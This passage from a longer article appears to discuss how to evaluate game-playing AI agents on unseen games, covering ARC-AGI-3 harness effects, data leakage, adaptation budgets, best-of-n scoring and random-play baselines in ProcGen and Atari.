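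The competition on the fully private games is a different test because entrants can build software specifically for the benchmark but must run it offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Here "public" refers to the leaderboard and does not mean that the agent was playing the 25 public games. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts as it plays. Its developers did not train it on the test games, although one submission switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six hours.

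### How much of the result comes from the software?

An agent can get a perfect score on the public games without any skill. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% by replaying recorded human moves. Scores on the public set are more useful for showing how much a harness can change a single model's results, as the table does for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Set-up on the 25 public games | Score |
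|---|---:|
| Standard harness, screens sent as text | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version, which keeps past reasoning and summarises long histories | 38.3% |
| Standard harness, screens sent as images | 47.3% |
| + higher limits on actions and time | 51.7% |
| + one continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.8% |
| + two files for notes, with advice on modelling the game | 70.1% |
| + a store of all past screens that the model can inspect | 94.1% |
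| + exact pixel values | 99.0% |

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the changes in the last six rows, adding each one to those before it. With their complete harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100%, compared with 40.7% in the official test. The gains might have been different if they had added the parts in another order. The rise from 47.3% to 51.7% also suggests that the official limits have a small effect, although Han and colleagues changed both the time limit and the action limit.

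*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model uses the program to plan. Across four combinations of model and reasoning effort, the harness raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%.

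Such a program may matter less for stronger models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested a version of the agent that was required to maintain only a written description of the game, though it could still run code. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, this version completed every public level using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

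These results may partly reflect generalising done by the people who wrote the software. To test this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that harnesses built this way are not a useful measure of general intelligence, because what works on the games their designers have seen may not work on others.

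Software that mainly provides memory is easier to defend. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model whose reasoning disappears after every move is at a disadvantage. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize initially defended its standard set-up as the fairest way to compare companies, but ARC Prize now publishes results with both harnesses. The adapter had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's score on hidden games, so the effect can't be the result of fitting software to the public ones.

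Some of the more elaborate harnesses also help outside ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues tested theirs on 21 text games with hidden rules from DiG-bench. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 games with the harness and 11 without it. At maximum effort, the difference was smaller, with 21 wins with the harness and 19 without it. This is decent evidence that the software has some general value. A stronger test would freeze the harness and compare the same model's results on the semi-private games with and without it.

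Choosing the best of several attempts can also inflate scores. In an earlier announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it with a different model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. They disclosed this rule, but the resulting score does not measure how any single agent performs when it plays each game once.

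### Leaks and prior knowledge

The public games have been online since March 2026, so newer models may have trained on them. Rodionov raises this possibility for GPT-5.6 Sol and treats its near-perfect results as evidence about the public games only. Comparing public and hidden scores can't show whether a model trained on the public games, since the gap between Sol's 13.3% and 7.8% could reflect the difference in difficulty. Comparing models trained before and after March 2026 would be more informative. If the newer models improve much more on the public games than on the hidden ones, it is more likely that they trained on the public games.

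The hidden games are better protected, but the strongest closed models are tested only on the semi-private games because they run on their companies' servers and can't enter an offline competition. The best-protected games therefore provide little evidence about the best models. The competition does show that an agent can score above 70% on hidden games without sending them to a company's servers.

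Another objection is that counting actions from the first encounter rewards prior knowledge. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games will probably guess sooner that a block should go on a matching square. An efficient agent may have learned quickly or started with the right idea, and the score does not distinguish the two.

The foundation mainly addresses this by restricting the games to core knowledge that nearly everyone has. The human testers also brought a lifetime of experience, so comparing them with a model that had no prior knowledge would hardly be fair. Familiarity with other games can also hurt a model's play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 records of play, and Rodionov notes that in some of them the models applied an idea from a familiar game where it didn't apply.

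This answer is only partly convincing. A company could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style without seeing a hidden one. The foundation says it will try to discount gains from such training, but it can't inspect the training data of a closed model. A high score would then show that the model had practised on a wide range of similar games, which is useful but different from learning an unfamiliar game quickly.

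Efficiency can be measured in dollars as well as actions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Familiar games and paused play

*AI GameStore* instead adapts popular titles into 100 games and scores models against human players. This can show how well a model handles the kinds of games people choose to play, which ARC-AGI-3's abstract puzzles can't. Adapting a game may also stop a memorised sequence of moves from working. But guides to the original may still explain the rules or a good strategy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game. A low score is more informative, because the model did badly despite this possible help.

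GameWorld (2026) contains 170 tasks in 34 browser games, so for claims about new games, its sample size is closer to 34 than to 170. Browsers normally download a game's code to run it, so public browser games are easy to collect as training data. GameWorld can test whether a model handles varied controls and goals, but it can't establish that the model hasn't seen the games before.

GameWorld also pauses play while the model works out its next move. Without the pause, a model that took ten seconds per move in a game running at 30 frames per second would miss 300 frames each time, and its score would mostly measure its speed. Pausing makes it possible to judge the quality of the model's decisions, but the resulting score does not show that the model could play in real time.

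Han and colleagues tested their harness with GPT-5.6 Sol on all 34 GameWorld games and on 10 of the 100 in *AI GameStore*. The agent beat the novice human baseline on the first set and the human median on the second. This supports their claim that the harness is useful beyond ARC-AGI-3, although ten games are a small sample of *AI GameStore*. If a game with a running clock pauses while the model thinks, a comparison with people is fair only if they can pause it too. Otherwise the model has unlimited time to think about a move that a person must make in a fraction of a second.

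## Deciding what the agent may learn from the new game first

After choosing the held-out games, researchers must decide how much of each game the agent may see before they score its performance. A paper can describe both an agent that has never trained on Pong and one that has trained on nine hours of recorded Pong as "tested on an unseen game", but only the first test is zero-shot. The data, play and computation the agent gets on the new game are its adaptation budget, and a transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing that budget.

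The table lists five common budgets, from strictest to loosest. "Features" are what a network computes from the screen before choosing an action.

| Budget | What a good score shows | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot play | The agent already has skills that work in the new game | Random play, and the same model before its training on games |
| Demonstrations to consult, with no weight updates | The agent can use examples from a new game | Copying the closest example |
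| A new output layer on frozen features | Features learned elsewhere capture what matters in the new game | The same layer on a frozen, untrained network |
| Full fine-tuning on recorded play | Earlier training helps the agent learn from recordings | The same network trained from scratch on the same recordings |
| Online practice | Earlier training helps the agent learn by trial and error | The same network practising from scratch for just as long |

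The order is only approximate, because an agent that practises online has to find the rewards itself, which can be harder than learning from a short recording of a good player.

### Zero-shot play

A good zero-shot score is strong evidence of transfer, because the agent had no chance to learn the new game. A poor score is harder to interpret. An agent that aims well may still score nothing if the new game puts "fire" on a different button, even though a few minutes of practice might have fixed that.

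*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes an agent that plays through ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. The team trained it on more than 500 games and tested it, with no further training, on four browser games. It beat people new to the games at two of the four, a jumping game and a flying game. The agent's instructions included the basic rules and controls, and each game paused while the agent chose its move.

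The team compared the agent with people and with GPT-5, but neither comparison shows how much the training on games contributed. The agent started as a general model that could already interpret pictures and text, so the team would also have needed to test that original model in the same four games as a control.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to imitate the players in 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games. They first tested it on ten commercial games without fine-tuning. This was not a held-out test, because they had trained on the whole dataset and the agent may have seen some of the levels. They found no significant difference in the agent's performance between games with fixed levels and games that generate new ones. That is mildly reassuring, but with only 15 attempts per game they could have missed a moderate difference.

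Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 on games it had not been trained on, including ASKA, a Viking survival game. DeepMind also let the agent practise in new games, with a Gemini model setting the tasks and judging the attempts. Scores from before and after practice belong in separate columns, because only those from before are zero-shot.

### Demonstrations to consult

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, built an agent that looks up examples while it plays. At each step, REGENT finds the 19 moments in a set of expert demonstrations that most resemble the current screen. It passes them, along with the expert's actions, to a network trained on other games and on robot tasks. It then mixes the network's choice with the action from the closest match, giving the copied action a weight of

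e^(−10d),

where d is the distance to that match on a scale from 0 to 1. If the match is exact, REGENT simply copies the expert. At a distance of 0.07 the copied action and the network count about equally, and at 0.3 copying counts for only 5%.

The control is an agent that has never trained on a game and always copies the closest match. With as few as 10,000 transitions (single steps of play) from a new Atari game, it outperformed JAT, a general-purpose agent trained on many games, even after the researchers fine-tuned JAT on the same demonstrations. REGENT consistently beat the copying agent, which is decent evidence that REGENT's earlier training helped.

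However, REGENT played no better than random in new environments when the researchers stopped mixing in the copied action. It seems to have learned from its earlier training when to depart from an example, but not how to play without one.

Sridhar and colleagues also trained a network from scratch on the demonstrations, and it learned little in most environments. Both this network and the fully fine-tuned JAT made only three passes over the demonstrations, and the smallest set amounts to about 11 minutes of Atari play. The network trained from scratch was therefore an easy baseline to beat, and copying was a more demanding one.

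The researchers held out the same five Atari games as Lee and colleagues. Every method struggled on Space Invaders and Star Gunner, where episodes last about ten times as long as in Pong. The main comparison omits both games, so REGENT's success on Atari covers three of the five.

An agent can also consult its own earlier attempts. Schmied and colleagues tested this on four held-out ProcGen games, where their agent scored higher on average than the methods they compared it with. But none of the agents improved from one attempt to the next, so the advantage did not come from learning from experience in the new game. The same method did improve over 40 attempts at finding an invisible goal in a small grid, a task that is hard to solve without remembering where one has already looked. Researchers who claim that an agent learns from its context should plot its score by attempt, because an average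 over all attempts can't show improvement.

### Training only a new output layer

Researchers can freeze most of the network and train only a new final layer that turns its features into actions. This gives the agent little room to learn the new game, so a good score is stronger evidence that the features are useful than it would be after full fine-tuning. The control should use an untrained network of the same design, because even random weights preserve some information about the screen, and a new layer can sometimes learn a fair amount from it.

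A poor score has several possible causes. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to fill in missing parts of Atari screens, froze it, and trained new layers on top for modified versions of Breakout, Freeway and Hero. The network did badly, and the researchers suspect that it missed small changes in how the games look and behave. It is unclear from this result whether freezing was the problem or whether filling in pictures was poor preparation for playing. Fine-tuning the same network without freezing it would show which was responsible. The Atari Pre-training Benchmark, covered in a later section, also uses frozen features.

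### Fine-tuning and the from-scratch control

A fine-tuned agent's score depends on both its earlier training and what it learned from the new game. Suppose an agent reaches a normalised score of 0.60 after ten hours of data from a new game. That score might only mean that the game is easy to learn. To check, evaluators can train the same network from random starting weights, using the same ten hours of data and the same number of updates. If this network also reaches 0.60, the earlier training contributed nothing. If it reaches 0.70, the earlier training did harm.

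Early results were mixed. Gato, an agent that DeepMind trained on many games and robot tasks, struggled with an unseen Atari game even after fine-tuning, whichever data it had trained on before. According to Sridhar and colleagues, its developers blamed the large differences between Atari games in visuals, controls and strategy. Results from one game are weak evidence for such a general explanation.

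Lee and colleagues had more success with their five held-out games. They fine-tuned a separate copy of their agent on each game, using 1% of a large set of recordings. They give this as a million steps in one place and roughly 500,000 transitions in another, but the smaller figure is probably right because the recordings hold 50 million steps per game. The pre-trained agent did better in all five games than a network trained from scratch on the same data.

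However, the two networks also used different learning methods. The pre-trained agent was a decision transformer, which predicts good actions from a sequence of past play, while the control used CQL, which estimates the value of each action. The transformer also processed 256 examples per update, compared with 32 when the researchers fine-tuned CQL. A better method or more computation could explain part of the gap. Comparing CQL with and without pre-training is a cleaner test, and the pre-trained version also did better there.

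The 1% figure also understates how much training it took to produce the data. The researchers sampled the data evenly from the whole history of a DQN agent learning the game, so it included skilled play from late in training. Someone first had to train DQN on the "new" game for 50 million steps. Both networks used the same data, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result shows only that the agent can learn quickly from a small sample of another agent's experience.

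Kumar and colleagues ran the missing control. Using the same five games and the same amount of data, they compared their pre-trained agent, scaled Q-learning, with an identical network that had no pre-training. The pre-trained version scored 45% higher on average. They had kept only the part of the network that processes the screen and restarted the later layers from random weights, so the gain came from learned features rather than ready-made strategies.

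Magne and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on two commercial games. For each game, they trained NitroGen on everything except that game, fine-tuned it on the game, and compared it with the same design trained from scratch on equal data and computation. Averaged over several amounts of data, pre-training raised the task completion rate by 10% in a roguelike seen from above at an angle and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. They suggest that the second game gained more because the training videos contained more games like it.

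With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation, and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. This pattern makes sense if the agent mainly carried over skills that many action games share.

All these gains are relative, so a 52% gain could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to about 15%, or from 50% to 76%. Papers should give both success rates next to the percentage.

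These tests equalize only the computation used on the new game. They leave out pre-training, which took eight days on 64 of Google's TPU chips for Lee and colleagues' largest network. That is reasonable if the pre-trained network will be used for many games. For someone who wants to master a single game, a more relevant comparison is a network trained from scratch with as much computation as pre-training and training on the new game used together.

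The from-scratch network also needs its own settings. A low learning rate may suit a pre-trained network but be far too slow for one that starts with random weights. If researchers tune only the pre-trained agent, part of its lead may come from the tuning.

### Online practice

When an agent practises online, its own play determines what data it gets. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, however good its features are.

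Whether an agent transfers to a new game may depend on where its data comes from. Kumar and colleagues' networks succeeded in a test where they learned from recorded play of five games, including Space Invaders, but did badly when they practised Space Invaders themselves. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poor exploration was the cause. Exploration matters much less when the recordings already contain rewarding moves. In modified versions of games it knew, their agent practised for 3 million frames and beat a DQN agent that had practised for 50 million.

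In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what an agent learns during a new game. They trained a world model, a network that predicts the next screen from recent screens and actions, on recordings of people playing some ARC-AGI-3 games. They then ran it on recordings of other games, and after each step the network updated all its weights on what had just happened.

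Most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next, so copying the last screen gets 98.8% of the cells right. The researchers therefore scored only the cells that a game rule had changed, such as those of a block that slides when pushed. They tracked 69 such rules in 20 games.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on changed cells |
|---|---:|
| Pre-trained, no updates in the new game | 18.4% |
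| Updates in the new game, no pre-training | 35.0% |
| Pre-trained, with updates in the new game | 69.1% |

Pre-training and practice together helped far more than either did alone. The researchers also tested whether the network needed to see a particular rule in action or only to get used to the game. For some rules, they withheld every step that involved the rule but kept the number of updates the same. Accuracy on those rules stayed close to that of the network with no updates. Other researchers could use this control to separate the effects of relevant experience and extra computation.

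The network didn't need to change all its weights. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. Updating only the last two blocks of the network lowered it by 4.6 points. A version that kept a running memory of the game but never updated its weights reached only 24%. It had been pre-trained on just 16 or 17 games, so this is weak evidence about how well memory would work after pre-training on more games.

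Better predictions helped less with play. The researchers paired the network with a simple program that explores each game, and let it take 1,000 actions in each of the 25 public games. The program alone scored 0.15 on ARC-AGI-3's scale of 0 to 100. It scored 0.18 with the frozen network and 0.46 with the updating one, which is about triple the program's score alone but still very poor play. Even with perfect predictions the program scored only 1.39, so it mainly lacked a way to work out what to aim for.

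### How the budget can reverse the conclusion

The budgets in these studies vary widely. The table gives them in hours of play, assuming the usual 60 frames per second and four frames per transition for Atari.

| Test | Play from the new game | Who was playing |
|---|---:|---|
| REGENT, Atari | 11 to 28 minutes | An expert |
| Decision transformer and scaled Q-learning, recorded play | About 9 hours | DQN, from beginner to skilled |
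| Scaled Q-learning, online practice | About 14 hours | The agent itself |
| NitroGen, comparison by type of task | 30 hours | People, in gameplay videos |

Magne and colleagues describe 30 hours as a small amount of data, but it is about 160 times REGENT's smallest budget. The terms "little data" and "rapid adaptation" are therefore too vague to be useful unless a paper also states how much data the agent used.

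The size of the budget can also affect whether pre-training appears to help at all. The invented learning curve below shows normalised scores for one agent in one new game.

| Hours of practice | Pre-trained | From scratch | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
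| 100 | 0.70 | 0.78 | −0.08 |

Teams that test at different times can all measure correctly and still reach different conclusions about pre-training. A team that tests only at three hours will find that pre-training more than triples the score, a team that tests only at 30 hours will find no effect, and a team that tests only at 100 hours will find that it does harm.

Curves like this are plausible because a pre-trained agent starts with skills that the other network has to learn, such as picking out moving objects. With enough practice the other network learns them too, and then the pre-trained agent's habits from old games may hold it back. NitroGen's average gains of 10% and 25% combine several amounts of data, so they can't show on their own whether the advantage shrinks as the data grows.

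Ratios can also mislead here. Pre-training multiplies the score by ten after one hour and by 3.5 after three, yet the difference in points is larger at three hours. Comparing how much practice each agent needs to reach a fixed score is often clearer. The pre-trained agent reaches 0.50 after 10 hours and the other after about 20, so pre-training saves roughly half the practice needed to reach that score. This would still be useful to someone who plans to train for 100 hours but might stop early.

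In Onoda and colleagues' results, some model rankings reverse once the models have had practice with a new game's rules. They compared their network with DreamerV3, a well-known world model that they pre-trained on the same games. The first time a rule came into play, DreamerV3 predicted 14.2% of the changed cells correctly and their network predicted 3.7%. Over all occurrences, DreamerV3 averaged 25.9% and their network 69.1%. Someone who could allow a little practice would have chosen the wrong model if they had tested only the first occurrence.

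DreamerV3's early lead may not reflect better knowledge. DreamerV3 wrongly predicted a change in about 3% of the cells that stayed the same, or more than 120 cells per screen, when only about 50 changed. A model that predicts so many changes will get some of them right by luck.

A separate experiment by Onoda and colleagues shows how a zero-shot test can hide a benefit of pre-training on more games. They trained versions of their network on 2 to 20 games and tested them on five others. Before any updates in the new games, no version predicted more than 3% of screens exactly. After updates on 1,000 steps of play, the version trained on 2 games predicted 26.8% of screens exactly and the version trained on 20 predicted 35.3%.

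The larger set also contained more recordings, but variety itself seems to have mattered. With similar amounts of data, 20 games gave 34.0% and 4 games gave 29.2%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the researchers pre-trained each version only once and developed the update method while looking at those same five games.

Researchers can guard against such reversals by testing both networks at the same widely spaced budgets, fixed in advance, such as 0, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The largest budget should ideally be long enough for the from-scratch network to stop improving, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it would have caught up. If that would take too much time or compute, researchers should state the budget in their claim. A limited result such as "helps with up to ten hours of practice" is still a good one.

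### Best-of-n scores

The number of attempts is part of the budget too. Some papers let an agent play a game several times and report only its best result, known as best-of-n. Suppose an agent completes a level in 20% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67,

so it has a 67% chance of appearing in the results as an agent that can complete the level. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance. With 20 attempts, both chances are about 99% or higher, and the difference between the agents has practically vanished.

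Best-of-n also favours erratic agents. Suppose one agent always scores 100, while another scores 40 in four attempts out of five and 200 in the fifth. The second agent averages only 72, but its best of five will average about 148. It would rank first even though the first agent outscores it in four attempts out of five.

*Game-TARS* reports the best of at least five runs for both the agent and GPT-5 in the four browser games, and the best scores from a group of at least four people. This is fairer than comparing an agent's best run with a human average, but the agent's best score comes from its luckiest run, while the best human score may come from the most talented person in the group. The scores show that the agent can sometimes match a good beginner, but not whether it usually does better or worse than a typical one.

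Selection can also work against the agent a paper promotes. For some rival methods in their fine-tuning test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a new copy after every 50,000 steps of pre-training, up to a million, and reported the best result. Their own agent still beat those methods, which makes its win more convincing.

Best-of-n is a sensible measure when the user can also try several times and keep the best result, as in a speedrun. Every agent and person should then get the same number of attempts, and the paper should state n and report the average next to the best.

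## Measuring what random play scores

Agents usually score so far above random play on games they trained on that the exact random score hardly matters. On unseen games, many agents score close to random play, so a small error in the random score can make a failure look like a success. An agent that averages 4 points has learned something useful if random play scores 1, but nothing if random play also scores 4. Researchers also use the random score as the zero point when they rescale scores, so an error in it affects every normalised score.

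Agents have often failed to beat random play on new material. In the learning track of GVGAI, a competition built on small arcade games, agents practised on two levels of each game and then played three hidden ones. *General Video Game AI* describes a random agent as the baseline that any learner should beat, but *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) reports that even the best entries did no better than random on the hidden levels. In text games, *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering* (2019) reports that one agent began to learn during training but was not significantly better than random on the test set.

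*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) compared a random player with an agent built on the language model GPT-4.1. On three private games from an early version of ARC-AGI-3, the agent solved five levels and the random player solved six, each with about 4,000 actions per game. The one-level difference means little, because the agent played only once and the random player's figure is the median of five runs. But without the random score, five solved levels would have looked like progress. Agents have improved a lot since then, and the one in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the 25 public games.

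The ARC Prize Foundation designed the full benchmark so that random play would score almost nothing. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every level after the first had to remain unsolved after a million random actions, and the foundation wanted a random player to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. The tutorial levels can be easier. In one public game, random play completes the first level once in 355 attempts. A random player will almost certainly fail that level in one attempt but has about a one in four chance of completing it within 100, so even on this benchmark, the random-play score depends on how many attempts the test allows.

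### Putting a random player in the agent's place

The safest way to measure the random-play score is to run the agent's own test program with a random player in place of the agent. This keeps the games, levels, starting positions, episode limits, available actions and the number of frames each action lasts the same.

Copying a random score from an earlier paper is riskier, since Machado and colleagues found that evaluation methods for Atari had come to vary widely. For Demon Attack, Cheng and colleagues give a random score of 152, while Bellemare and colleagues give 289. An agent that scored 200 would be better than random by the first figure and worse by the second. Bellemare and colleagues' random player chose a new action on every frame, although their learning agents held each action for five frames. A player that chooses a random action 60 times a second mostly jitters in place, while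 one that does so 12 times a second travels farther. Their random scores are therefore not quite the right baseline even for their own agents.

The action set affects how a random player behaves because several actions may do the same thing. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tried all 15 ProcGen actions from the same positions and compared the results. In FruitBot, the 15 actions have only four distinct effects, and six of them move the player left or right. A random player moves sideways 40% of the time when choosing among the 15 actions and half the time when choosing among the four effects, so it should choose from the same actions as the agent.

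Random play also varies from one episode to the next. The standard error of the floor, which shows how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one, is

s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. In Heist, a ProcGen game about collecting keys and opening locks, completing a level earns 10 points and failing earns 0. Random play completes about 32% of levels, so s is about 4.6. The standard error would be 1.0 after 20 episodes and 0.05 after 10,000. Keshari used 384, which gives 0.24. Random play doesn't need a neural network, so thousands of episodes are usually affordable.

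Random play needs to be scored separately on the training levels and the held-out levels. In Heist, it averaged 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, but if the training levels are easier, part of an agent's drop in score on the held-out levels comes from the difference in difficulty rather than from what the agent learned.

The random player and the agent should also face the same selection of levels. ProcGen picks a different selection each time unless the researcher fixes the random seed. Keshari compared two network designs on three selections of held-out Heist levels and found p-values from 0.028 to 0.27. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, a researcher who used only one selection could have reported a significant difference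 or no significant difference, depending on the selection.

### One trained network, two scores

Keshari's main experiment covers eight ProcGen games. In each game, Keshari trained networks on 200 levels for 8 million steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and tested them on 100 other levels. Keshari trained two network designs three times each, giving six networks per game and 48 in all. Each network played 384 episodes on each set of levels, as did the random player.

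Keshari tested every network in two ways. Sampled play follows the policy's probabilities, so an action with a probability of 0.3 comes up 30% of the time. Greedy play always takes the most likely action. The table gives average returns on the held-out levels, with Keshari's conclusion on whether each differs from random play.

| Game | Random | Sampled | Verdict | Greedy | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
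| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | Above | 17.89 | Above |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | Above | 25.79 | Above |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | Above | 0.60 | Below |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | Above | 3.57 | Unclear |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | Above | 0.82 | Above |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | Unclear | 3.19 | Unclear |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | Unclear | 2.28 | Unclear |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | Unclear | 0.45 | Below |

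In Miner, sampled play scored five times the random-play floor, while greedy play by the same networks scored about half the floor. This happened in all six runs. A researcher who tested only greedy play would conclude that training had made the agent worse than random, although the sampled policy, which is the one PPO trained, was clearly better. In FruitBot, however, greedy play scored higher than sampled play in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

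In Heist, sampled play completed about 29% of the held-out levels, random play 32% and greedy play 5%. Sampled play was therefore no better than chance, and greedy play was much worse. Without the random-play score, sampling would seem to work well because it did so much better than greedy play.

After longer training, for 25 million steps, the score for sampled play on Heist's training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, far above the floor there. On held-out levels it was 3.00, still indistinguishable from random. Training time was not the only change, because the longer runs also used 256 copies of the game at once instead of 16. In these runs, one network design had a significantly smaller gap between its training and held-out scores than the other. This is weaker evidence of better generalisation than it would normally be, because neither design had clearly beaten random play on the held-out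 levels.

A policy can spread its probability widely across actions and still play well, so this spread can't reliably replace a measured floor as a test for failed training. Under the cut-offs Keshari chose, checking the spread flagged six of the eight games, including Miner and FruitBot, where sampled play was far above random. Part of the problem is that between 32% and 66% of the measured spread was between buttons with identical effects.

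These agents were fairly weak, and it is possible to generalise in Heist, so Keshari's result describes the agents and does not show a limit of the game. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) reports the best results up to then on Heist's held-out levels, from an agent that can take exploratory actions during the test.

Keshari also checked the published code of twelve earlier ProcGen projects. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven used sampled play for agents trained with methods like PPO. Only two set this explicitly in the test code, while the other nine inherited it from a default setting or from the training code. Six of the eleven reported a running average taken during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the network. A reader often can't tell from a paper which kind of play produced its scores. These findings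 don't show that any published score is wrong, and sampling was generally the better choice for undecided policies.

Whether an agent should be tested with greedy or sampled play also depends on the learning algorithm. DQN estimates the value of each action, and the policy it learns is to take the action with the highest estimate. PPO trains a policy that samples its actions, so always taking the most probable action tests a different policy from the one trained.

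This study held out levels, not games, so its numbers do not carry over to held-out games. The same measurement problems arise there and are probably worse. An agent facing unfamiliar screens has less reason to prefer one action to another, so its most likely action may be close to arbitrary. It may also be confidently wrong, in which case sampling its actions won't help much. On a new level, researchers can compare the agent's score with its score on training levels of the same game. They have no such comparison in a zero-shot test on a new game, so they rely more on the random-play score.

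### How a trained agent can score below random

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can tell which is correct 80% of the time. If it plays greedily and can't remember its failures, it will keep trying the same door. With one try, it succeeds 80% of the time and random play 50%. With ten tries, the agent still succeeds 80% of the time, but random play succeeds 99.9% of the time. An agent that is better than chance at picking the correct door can therefore score below random play if the episode limit is high enough.

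In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues built a test like this from pictures of clothing. The agent had to name the item in each picture and lost a point for every wrong guess until it got the answer right. A DQN agent either got it right the first time or repeated its wrong guess for the rest of the episode. The researchers also tried two other versions, one that guessed randomly after a first mistake and one that worked through the remaining labels in order. All three did equally well in training, but the two other versions did better than the DQN agent on new pictures.

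An agent without a memory therefore often needs some randomness. If door a is correct with probability p(a), and the agent tries it with probability π(a), the expected number of tries is

Σ p(a) / π(a).

The average number of tries is smallest when π(a) is proportional to √p(a). With the two doors, the agent should try the likelier one two-thirds of the time. It then needs 1.8 tries on average, compared with 2 for random play. Greedy play has no finite average, because one time in five it never opens the right door.

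Ghosh and colleagues also trained a PPO agent on only 50 levels of ProcGen's Maze. The agent's score on new mazes fell during training and ended below the score of its initial random policy.

Duplicate buttons could produce low greedy scores in another way. Suppose a policy gives a probability of 20% to each of three buttons that move left and 40% to "up". Moving left has a total probability of 60%, but greedy play chooses "up". Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. In Miner this changed the kind of move on 38% of steps, but the average return was still only 0.47, so duplicate buttons probably don't explain the result. Repeating moves that fail is a more likely cause, although Keshari did not isolate it.

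A programming mistake can also cause repetition. Rudakov and colleagues wrote an agent that explores by trying untested actions, but it failed to record actions that reset the level. In the official evaluation, it kept choosing such an action and solved 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 in their later runs.

An agent may also learn habits that keep it from rewards that random play finds by chance. In Elevator Action, Bellemare and colleagues' random player averaged 1,041 points, while DISCO averaged 4.6 after training on the game. Jin and colleagues' agents scored zero in both Montezuma's Revenge and Elevator Action. Random play scores almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, so a zero there is what an unskilled player would get. A zero in Elevator Action may be far below the random score, so it is worth checking whether the agents were stuck or the two groups had set up the game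 differently.

### Stricter floors

Beating random play is sometimes too easy. Bellemare and colleagues also tested a player that repeats one action throughout the game, and reported the best action for each game. Repeating that action scored higher than random play in 27 of 55 games, lower in 25 and the same in three.

| Game | Random | Best single action | Best of five learning agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
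| Freeway | 0 | 21 | 19.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,804 |
| Tennis | −24 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Journey Escape | −18,202 | 0 | −8,441 |
| Video Pinball | 20,021 | 705 | 16,871 |

Doing nothing is the best single action in Tennis and Journey Escape. It is a fairer baseline than random play in games where a player loses points mainly by acting. The learning agents in Tennis scored almost 24 points more than random play, but they did no better than a player that never serves.

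**One constant action** is a better baseline than random play when a single movement gets most of the way to the goal. In Freeway, holding "up" beats every learning agent in the table. In Farebrother and colleagues' test, DQN scored 15.8 in a new Freeway mode. To judge whether that score shows substantial transfer, as comparison with a near-zero baseline suggests, one would also need to know what holding "up" scores in that mode.

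A network with random weights takes the screen as input but has had no training. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) used such networks to study the benchmarks themselves. They are a fair baseline for claims that training helped, because an untrained network may already respond consistently to the screen or hold one direction for a long time. One network could score unusually high or low by chance, so researchers should average over many rather than keep the best of a thousand, which would amount to searching for a good player.

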